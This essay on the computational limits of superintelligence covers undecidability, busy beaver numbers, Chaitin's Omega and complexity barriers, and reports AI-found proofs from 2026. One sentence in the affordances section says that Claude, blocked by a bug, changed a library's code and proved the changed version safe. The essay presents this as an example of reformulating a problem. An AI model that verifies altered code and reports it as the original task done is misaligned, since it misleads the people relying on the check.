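A machine can use every one of these methods, and programmers have already turned many of them into software. People's skill at working around undecidable problems is therefore no evidence that they are more than computers. The methods don't get a superintelligence past the halting theorem either, because a program that chooses cleverly between proving, guessing and declining to answer is still a single program, so the theorem applies to it. And sometimes people need an answer to the original question. A mathematician who wants to know whether the Collatz conjecture is true gains little from a version of the loop that is cut off after a million steps.

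Some critics think the human advantage is the ability to notice that a problem can be changed and what it can be changed into. The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a similar argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Living things look for affordances, the opportunities and obstacles their surroundings offer them. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. No list of its uses is complete, and nobody can deduce the next use from the earlier ones. The three argue that an algorithm is confined to the categories its designers gave it, so it can recombine known uses but never discover a new one. An organism can discover new uses because it has to keep itself alive and so has goals of its own.

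In a 2024 paper with other colleagues, Jaeger applied a similar argument to problem-solving in general. Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, they have to pick out what is relevant to it. He and his colleagues argue that this step, which turns a vague problem into a precise one, is not a computation.

Several commenters on *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* reply to Schlereth that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it and do whatever it does. This does not settle the dispute with Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, because it assumes that the physics of living things is computable, and they deny that algorithms can capture what organisms do.

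Any use of a screwdriver that a person can describe is a finite piece of text, and a simple program can generate every finite text. The hard part is telling which of those texts describe good uses. People do this by imagining the result or trying it out, and a robot can try things out too. When it does, it gets information that was not in its program.

The claim about fixed categories fits older AI systems, in which programmers wrote the concepts by hand. A system that learns forms many of its categories from data. Its basic operations stay the same, but so do the laws of physics that govern a brain. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can answer that such a system still pursues goals that someone else gave it, which may be a good reason to deny that it is an agent in the way an animal is. But the ability to find a way around an obstacle doesn't obviously depend on where the goal came from. When a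 bug kept Claude from proving a library safe, Claude could change the code and prove the new version safe, even though someone else had given it the goal of verifying the library.

Picking out what is relevant also doesn't have to work every time. Perhaps no algorithm can guarantee that it has found everything that matters to a problem, but people constantly overlook things too. To separate people from machines, the critics would need to show that people find good reformulations in a way that no program could match. They cannot show this from a finite record of human inventions, because some program would produce the same record. They may still be right that organisms do something non-computable. If so, a superintelligence on ordinary chips would lack an ability that people have.

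## How far intelligence has pushed into the halting problem

No program can settle every halting question, but people and computers often settle individual ones. Busy beaver numbers are one way to measure their progress. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced them in 1962 as a kind of competition. BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting.

### Why busy beaver numbers are a good yardstick

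BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take from a blank tape before halting. Anyone who knows BB(n) can therefore tell whether a given n-state machine halts from a blank tape. They run it for BB(n) steps, and if it is still going, it will never stop. BB(3) is 21, for instance, so a three-state machine that takes a 22nd step will run forever. The method also covers machines that need an input, because a machine can start by writing its own input, using some extra states. A program that calculated BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

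Any number larger than BB(n) would also settle which n-state machines halt, so no program can produce even an upper bound for every n. For every computable function f, BB(n) eventually exceeds f(n) and stays above it. To see why, take a machine with k states that reads a number n from its tape, computes f(n) and then counts up to f(n) before halting. A second machine can write n in binary on a blank tape with about log₂ n states, one for each digit. Joined together, the two machines have about k + log₂ n states and run for more than f(n) steps. If k is 500 and n is 1,000, that is about 510 states. The other 490 can go unused, so BB(1,000) is larger than f(1,000), and the same holds for every larger n.

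People can still learn individual values of the busy beaver function. But as bbchallenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateurs, explains, each value requires a proof about every Turing machine of a given size. No single method works for all sizes, so people sooner or later need new ideas to reach the next value.

### From five states to six

By 1983 mathematicians had proved the first four values of BB, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. No one proved that this number is BB(5) until 2024.

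A five-state Turing machine can have about 17 trillion possible rule tables. Removing duplicates left about 181 million machines, and about a quarter of these halted within 100 million steps. For the rest, the bbchallenge participants wrote programs that each recognised some kinds of endless behaviour, such as repeating the same pattern further along the tape each time. A few machines fitted none of these kinds and needed individual proofs. A proof checker accepted the complete argument.

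Six-state machines have about 3,500 times as many possible rule tables as five-state machines, and some run far longer before halting. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the longest-running halting six-state machine known in 1990 ran for about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ steps. In June 2025 the contributor mxdys found one that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens. A second tower would contain 10↑↑8 tens, and a third would contain as many tens as the value of the second. BB(6) is larger than the third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes such numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

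Nobody ran the machine for that long. The searchers use programs that prove general rules about how a machine behaves over many steps, then apply them to skip ahead. So even the answer "halts", which anyone could in theory confirm by waiting, can depend entirely on reasoning.

Finding BB(6) exactly requires determining whether each six-state machine halts. There were 1,618 machines still undecided when Brubaker described the search in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2025), gave the number as 1,416 in November 2025. The September 2026 issue of *TMBR* (2026) records a fall from 964 to 797 within that month and attributes much of it to AI solvers. By 30 October 2026, 608 were left, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. AI played a much larger part in settling the most recent thousand machines than it did in the work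 on BB(5). One contributor also used the AI system Aristotle and GPT-6 to settle 21 of the 60 remaining machines with two states and five symbols.

The count may make BB(6) look closer to being solved than it is, because people settle the easier machines first. BB(6) would stay unknown if no method could settle even one machine, and there is a good candidate for such a machine.

### Antihydra

Its name is Antihydra, and mxdys picked it out in June 2024. Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what it does. stdio.be's *Claude Gemini And Me Go Hunt The Busy Beaver* (2025) gives the equivalent as a short program, which amounts to this:

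```
a = 8
b = 0
while b is not -1:
    if a is even:
        b = b + 2
    otherwise:
        b = b - 1
    a = 3a/2, rounded down
```

In the first ten rounds, a takes the values 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303. Seven of these are even and three are odd, so b starts at 0 and becomes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10, 12 and 11. The program halts only if the odd values ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

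If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, b would rise by half a point per round on average, and we could work out the chance that it ever falls to −1. Let p be the chance that b ever drops one below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it goes up by two and then has to drop by one three times, so p = ½ + ½p³. The relevant solution is about 0.618. From 11, b would have to fall by a net twelve to reach −1, and the chance of that is 0.618¹², or about 0.3%. Once b reaches 1,000, which should take around 2,000 rounds, the chance that it ever falls to −1 is about one in 10²⁰⁹.

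Busy beaver researchers call such a machine "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". Hardly anyone doubts that it runs forever, but the argument is not a proof, because nothing in the program is random and starting from 8 produces one definite sequence. Other starting values do make the program halt. It stops in the first round from 9, after four rounds from 6 (the sequence is 6, 9, 13, 19), and after seven rounds from 10.

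For any pattern of k evens and odds, exactly one number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 produces that pattern in its first k rounds, because each round can be undone if one tracks only remainders after division by powers of two. So every conceivable way for the program to halt occurs for some starting value. A proof that Antihydra runs for ever must therefore use something particular to its starting value, 8, but after a few dozen rounds the sequence has no visible connection with 8 except that it was calculated from there. The proof would not need to show that odd and even numbers are equally common, only that the odd ones never exceed two thirds of the total, but nobody knows how to prove even that.

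BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists about twenty other six-state machines of this sort, which follow a fairly simple rule but lead to a hard mathematical problem. Some of them almost certainly halt, but after too many steps for anyone to have observed it. Another has an estimated 60% chance of eventually repeating itself and a 40% chance of halting.

### Machines built to test conjectures

Antihydra turned up in a search. People have also designed machines to halt only if a particular conjecture is false, and they compete to make them small. If a machine like this has n states, anyone who proves the value of BB(n) has in principle settled the conjecture too. The smallest ones listed by late 2026 include:

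| The machine halts only if | States | Status |
|---|---|---|
| some power of 2 above 2⁸ has no digit 2 in base 3 | 14 | open |
| the Collatz rule has a second cycle | 14 | open |
| Goldbach's conjecture is false | 21 | open |
| an odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors | 37 | open |
| Fermat's Last Theorem is false | 90 | never halts (1994) |
| the Riemann hypothesis is false | 95 | never halts (2026) |
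| ZFC is inconsistent | 215 | ZFC cannot prove that it never halts |

The machines involved are much smaller than most people would guess. Finding BB(5) took decades, and a proof of the value of BB(14), if anyone ever found one, would have to contain answers to two well-known problems in number theory. Nobody could get those answers by running the machines for BB(14) steps.

The machine in the last row searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and a consistent ZFC cannot prove that this search never ends. A consistent ZFC therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215). If ZFC proved that BB(215) is some number N, it could also prove, by writing out the run, that the machine is still running after N steps. It could then prove that the machine never halts and so that ZFC is consistent, which a consistent ZFC cannot prove. The argument also covers every number of states above 215, because a larger machine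 can leave the extra states unused.

Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first machine of this kind in 2016, with about 8,000 states. Others reduced that to 745, then 643, and in August 2025 to 432. After that, AI did much of the work of reducing the number further. In September 2026 one person used GPT-6 Astra to reach 387 states, then 314 and 256 within eight days. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine followed in October, and Elliot Glazer produced a machine-checked proof for it in Peano arithmetic.

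The number has fallen because the coding improved, not because ZFC turned out to be weaker than people thought. ZFC could not prove the value of BB(215) in 2016 either, but nobody could show that then. ZFC does settle BB(5), so the first busy beaver number it cannot determine is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson considers conjecturing that it is BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9), and a reader replies that he might as well be bolder and say BB(6). Antihydra could make the reader right, if it runs forever and ZFC cannot prove that it does. Nobody has evidence of that beyond the difficulty of the problem.

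Set theorists are confident that the 215-state machine never halts, and ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves it. They know much more about this machine than about Antihydra, which is far smaller. The bound of 215 states applies only to ZFC, and other theories have their own bounds. The February issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 372-state machine whose halting Peano arithmetic cannot settle, and a separate machine whose halting ZFC plus a large cardinal axiom cannot settle. ZFC can settle the 372-state machine, as well as a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the 192-state machine's discoverer used an OpenAI model to find it in November. It is smaller than the 215-state machine but does not lower the bound for ZFC, because ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent.

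### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting question

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of where a certain function of complex numbers is zero, which does not look like a question about a program. An equivalent version is about counting primes. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this model by not much more than √n.

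In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in the expected number of primes up to n is always less than √n × ln n / (8π) from n = 2,657 onwards. If the hypothesis is false, some n breaks this bound. For n = 10,000, the expected number of primes is about 1,246 and the actual number is 1,229, so the error is about 17, which is below the bound of almost 37. A program that checks each n in order from 2,657 and halts at the first exception will therefore run for ever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

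Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear turned a similar test of the Riemann hypothesis into a 744-state Turing machine in 2016. In the autumn of 2026, Joseph Shunia reduced the machine to 120 states, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 95. At that point nobody could prove whether any of these machines halted, and running them could give an answer only if the hypothesis was false.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's internal Claude models. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. It follows that none of those machines ever halts. The proof also shows that Koellner's example, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, is consistent.

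Hardly anyone has read a proof of that length, so confidence in it comes from checking. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people established within a day that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is valid. They compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's standard library, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC, but as long as they are consistent, any program they prove never halts does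 in fact never halt.

People know that the 95-state machine never halts, but they can't yet explain why in terms they can follow. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers runs to 265 pages, yet it derives the central inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it leaves unproved. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and one could reasonably wonder whether the usual axioms were strong enough to prove or disprove it. Several generations of the best mathematicians failed to settle it, but not because the axioms were too weak. We should therefore be cautious about inferring from the much shorter history of Antihydra that the axioms are too weak to settle that problem.

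### How many problems ability has settled

The evidence of AI's mathematical ability extends beyond one famous theorem, which could be a fluke. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and found that AI systems, alone or with people, had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, the kind of result one would expect from raw speed, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

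Most of these problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, are not strictly halting questions, but whether a search for a proof ever succeeds is always a halting question. For 32 of the most-discussed problems, people now know much more about how such a search ends than they did in the spring. The provers got better in those months while the axioms and the theory of computation stayed the same, which is very direct evidence that more ability settles more instances.

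The success rate on a broader set of problems is lower. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Full solutions came to about 6% of everything the model tried. Each result took roughly three hours of the computing that ordinary subscribers use, so the model may well have solved more with more computing. Still, most of the problems stayed open, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether a better model would find a proof or no proof exists.

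A list of open problems is also an unrepresentative sample of mathematical questions. Mathematicians tend to work on questions that connect with things they already understand, where there is some hope of an answer. A six-state machine selected because no known method could settle whether it halts has no such connections. Antihydra, one such machine, has a rule that can be stated in one line, but it was still unsolved after the autumn in which AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis.

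### Chaitin's theorem

There are also questions on which a better prover makes no difference. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin constructed infinitely many of them from a single number that he called Ω (capital omega).

Suppose a universal machine reads a program one bit at a time, and a coin toss decides each bit. Each program marks its own end, so no complete program is the beginning of another. Ω is the probability that the machine receives a complete program that halts. Each halting program of n bits adds 1/2ⁿ to Ω. If the only halting programs were 10 and 110, for example, Ω would be 1/4 + 1/8, which is 0.011 in binary. A real universal machine has infinitely many halting programs, and the binary digits of Ω go on for ever without a pattern.

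The first n of these digits contain the answer to every halting question about programs of up to n bits. The method is the same as in the earlier example with ten programs, except that each program that halts adds 1/2 to the power of its length to a total, instead of adding one to a count. Eventually the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will then run for ever, because if it halted, it would add at least 1/2ⁿ and push the total above Ω. Extracting the answers would take impractically long, since the waiting time grows about as fast as busy beaver numbers do, but a few thousand digits would contain enough information to settle every row of the table above.

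By Chaitin's theorem, a sound formal system whose axioms contain n bits of information can determine at most n + c digits of Ω. The information in the axioms is the length in bits of the shortest program that lists them, and c is a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine but not on the axioms.

The proof for the first digits of Ω is short. Write a program P that contains the n-bit description of the axioms together with a fixed routine of c bits, so that P is n + c bits long. P does the following:

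1. It generates theorems of the system until they have established the first n + c digits of Ω.
2. It uses those digits to find every halting program of up to n + c bits, and collects their outputs.
3. It prints a number that is not among these outputs, and halts.

If the system could determine that many digits, P would halt. But P is itself n + c bits long, so its output would have to be among those it had collected. This is a contradiction, so the system can never determine all of the first n + c digits. Chaitin proved that a similar limit holds for digits scattered through the sequence.

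In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu calculated the first 64 digits of Ω for one particular universal machine by working out whether enough short programs halt, much as busy beaver researchers do. The 215-state machine gives a rough limit on how many digits ZFC can determine. Its table has 430 entries with 861 possibilities each, or about 4,200 bits. So ZFC probably contains no more than a few thousand bits of information, and it can determine at most that many digits of Ω, plus a constant.

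Cleverness does not help here because it cannot change what follows from the axioms. It helps a prover find their consequences sooner, including some that a slower prover would never reach in practice. If the Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms people already accept, for example, a good enough mathematician could prove it without any new information. But when a digit of Ω lies beyond the limit, the system proves neither that it is 0 nor that it is 1, so it contains no proof for a better mathematician to find.

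Such a prover can still add the missing digit as an axiom, which works if the digit is right. But someone who knows only the old axioms has an even chance of guessing wrong, and the chance of guessing a hundred digits correctly is about one in 10³⁰. A large cardinal axiom is a safer addition, because set theorists have independent reasons for accepting it. Writing one down takes perhaps a few hundred bits, though, so it raises the limit by only about that much, however large the infinities it asserts.

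The theorem also applies to a superintelligence if its behaviour is computable and the digits it asserts are always right. The length of its whole program, including everything it has learned, then limits how many digits it can assert. An AI with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each could in principle be right about some 16 trillion digits of Ω, vastly more than ZFC can determine. But training can only put those digits there if somebody has the right answers to train on.

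## Limits on efficient computation, proved and conjectured

For most of the tasks people care about, the amount of computation required is a much tighter limit than computability. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through 60 towns. The halting theorem doesn't rule out a solution, because there are finitely many routes and a program could measure every one and pick the shortest. But there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

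Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time and memory, grow with the size of the input. Some of the limits it describes have been proved, but many others were only conjectures, which researchers believed mainly because nobody had managed to refute them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of these conjectures and proved several others.

### Finding a solution and checking one

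In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. But with three billion users there are about 10²²²⁸ possible groups, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

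P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, a list of 300 users is evidence that such a group exists. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that solutions that are quick to check are always quick to find.

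A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are NP-hard, so either all of them have polynomial-time programs or none does. The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, and a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions.

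For n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices of values. A computer that tests 10¹⁸ of them a second takes about one second for 60 variables, two weeks for 80, 40,000 years for 100, and three times the present age of the universe for 120. A computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables in the same time. If the method took n² steps instead of 2ⁿ, the faster computer could handle inputs a thousand times larger.

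These definitions concern the worst case. A program counts as solving a problem in polynomial time only if it is fast on every input. A problem can therefore be NP-hard even if most inputs people meet in practice are easy.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Some computable problems are certainly intractable. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states, roughly, that programs with substantially more time can solve problems that no faster program can. The proof adds a clock to the halting argument:

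```
D(p):
    run p on its own text for at most 2ⁿ steps,
        where n is the length of p
    if p has answered "yes":
        answer "no"
    otherwise:
        answer "yes"
```

This version of D always stops, after somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps. Suppose a program Q gave the same answers as D in n⁵ steps. From n = 23 onwards, n⁵ is smaller than 2ⁿ, so Q would finish running on its own text before D's clock ran out. (If Q is too short, its author can lengthen it with a comment.) D would then give the opposite of Q's answer, so no such Q can exist. The argument works for any fixed power of n.

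The theorem also covers questions people might ask, such as whether a program stops within N steps. This is decidable, but if N has 30 digits, checking by running the program could take almost 10³⁰ steps. No method can answer the question in polynomial time for every program and every N, because such a method would also give D's answers in polynomial time.

The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is another example. It is decidable, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm for it needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. A quantum computer would still need exponentially many steps, since an ordinary computer can simulate it with only an exponential slowdown.

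A superintelligence on ordinary chips is a program, so the halting theorem and the time hierarchy theorem both apply to it. The time hierarchy theorem implies that, for some solvable problems, the number of steps required grows exponentially with the size of the input. Better hardware would shorten each step but wouldn't change that growth.

### Supposed barriers that were never there

For most problems, nobody has a proof of this kind. Researchers instead assume that a few problems are hard, and show that a fast program for another problem would give a fast program for one of these hard ones.

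One problem assumed to be hard is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then for each number searches inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps. Another is finding the shortest distance between every pair of n places in a road network, which the textbook methods do in about n³ steps. According to the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, no method can lower the exponents 2 and 3 at all.

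The evidence for these hypotheses was thin. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note that Fortnow's co-blogger, William Gasarch, wrote about two years earlier. He believed them mainly because many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, though he acknowledged that "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Both problems translate into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only a few entries of the product matter. Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute the whole product in 1982, using an identity that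 Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981. The new algorithm leaves out the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed. The ingredients for disproving the hypotheses had been in print for over 40 years.

Researchers had also proved that many other problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths. Such a proof is a method for turning a fast program for one problem into a fast program for another, so many of those problems now have faster programs too.

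The practical gain is tiny. If we compare only the exponents, the new method for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the saving to reach half.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a larger supposed barrier, was refuted later in October. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic published programs that need fewer steps. In OpenAI's bound, the exponent is roughly n × log log n / √log n, which grows a little more slowly than n. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the company's algorithm on 16 October with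 no human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler refutation that appeared within a month.

This discovery matters for theory because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, but it hardly matters for practical computing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has over 39,000 digits, so no computer will ever hold an input large enough to benefit.

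In November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding one among the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Polynomial-time algorithms for it have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they took depended on how many digits the prices and quantities had. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, that number depends only on how many quantities and constraints there are. Researchers had been unsure whether such an algorithm existed.

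### Barriers that turned out to be real

AI also proved that some suspected barriers exist. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, we give each point in a network one of k colours. Each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour required at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one point's colour fixes the colours of all the points connected to it. Khot conjectured that a small amount of inconsistency makes the problem very hard. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than 1%.

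As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the Unique Games proof implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique. Suppose we want to split people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A 1995 algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split does. The proof implies that no polynomial-time program can guarantee 88% unless P = NP.

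On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of the same n! products, except that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs make it possible to compute the determinant in about n³ steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take around 2ⁿ.

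Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns calculations made up only of additions and multiplications. Computing the permanent this way requires a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The lower bound is far below 2ⁿ, so methods that take far fewer than 2ⁿ operations may exist. The proof also leaves open whether a program that works with individual binary digits could find the permanent in polynomial time.

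Expert opinion had been wrong in this direction too. Multiplying two n × n tables takes about n³ steps by the school method, and Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that a smaller exponent is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent could be lowered to 2. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. That evening it also released a proof about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about N log N operations for N measurements. OpenAI's method needs only about N√(log N), and OpenAI proved that nothing much better is possible with operations of that kind.

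More intelligence can therefore show that a supposed barrier doesn't exist, as with 3SUM, but it cannot overturn a theorem. It can sometimes find a method that the theorem doesn't cover. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the n² barrier for 3SUM had been proved only for programs that learn about the numbers in a restricted way, by testing the signs of weighted sums of three of them at a time. Those proofs are still correct, and Claude's algorithm works differently. A superintelligence might get around the limit on the permanent in the same way. But the time hierarchy theorem covers every program, so no computer could get around it by using a different method.

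### P versus NP

As of 3 December 2026, no solution to the P versus NP problem was public. Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that AI has settled the Riemann hypothesis. He believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient program, including every neural network of a reasonable size, fails on a problem such as finding 300 people who are all friends with one another. Fortnow thinks that nobody understands computation well enough to prove this.

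A commenter named Patrick replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in a few months, and asks how anyone could be confident that centuries of human research would fail. He compares the problem with Johannes Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Its proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, which must have looked just as hopeless a few hundred years ago.

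Aaronson is more optimistic than Fortnow about a proof of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he says that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. After the matrix multiplication result, which he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Fortnow may be right that the proof needs ideas nobody has yet, but his own record of predicting progress counts against ruling it out for a lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding his proofs within five years.

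*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes speculation that AI companies are holding back discoveries that would break encryption. Aaronson is virtually certain that they have something of the kind, but he does not trust the details he has heard. None of this is evidence about P versus NP that anyone outside the companies can check.

If P = NP, a program could find a proof of any theorem in time polynomial in the length of its shortest formal proof. Gödel raised this possibility in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Fortnow recalls an old joke that whoever proved P = NP would win all seven of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes by using the program to solve the other six problems. The program still couldn't prove independent statements, because they have no proof.

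Even if P = NP, a polynomial-time program for NP-complete problems might be too slow to be useful. Leonid Levin described one candidate in 1973, a program that runs all other programs side by side, giving more time to the short ones, and checks whatever solutions they produce. If any program finds solutions in polynomial time, Levin's does too, but it is slower by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of the fast program's length in bits. For a fast program 1,000 bits long, that factor would be about 10³⁰¹. Conversely, even if P ≠ NP, there could be programs that solve nearly every case people care about.

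### Whether hard problems would keep AI weak

Some writers have argued that complexity will stop AI from becoming much more powerful than people. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam suggested that the work needed to design a mind might grow with the square of that mind's intelligence, or even faster. Under the square rule, a mind twice as intelligent as its makers can do twice as much design work, so it could produce a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they were. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it, so improvement would gradually stop.

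Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* tries to refute this kind of argument. As he reconstructs it, the argument is that most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. The agent would therefore earn only slightly greater rewards, which would add up to little in the long run. He thinks every step is doubtful or false.

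He responds to the claim that intelligent tasks are intractable by arguing that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet people have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities. In 2012 a planning program solved a satisfiability problem with 1.12 million variables, although testing every choice for just 120 variables would take longer than the universe has existed. Practical problems usually have a structure that programs can exploit.

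Gwern also mentions chess. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem and does not depend on P ≠ NP. But computers have beaten world champions since 1997, because they only have to play better than their opponents, on a board of 64 squares.

An approximate answer is often enough. By 2007 programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, as they do with undecidable problems. For example, warehouse operators can paint lines on the floor to guide robots that steer badly.

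Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents can use methods whose number of steps grows at the same rate, while one agent is thousands of times faster or has thousands of times more hardware. He argues that the faster agent might handle inputs two or ten times as large, which is more than a slight difference. This argument is strong for a method that takes n² steps but weak for one that takes 2ⁿ, where even a millionfold advantage adds only about 20 variables. On exponentially hard problems with no structure to exploit, the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than the rest.

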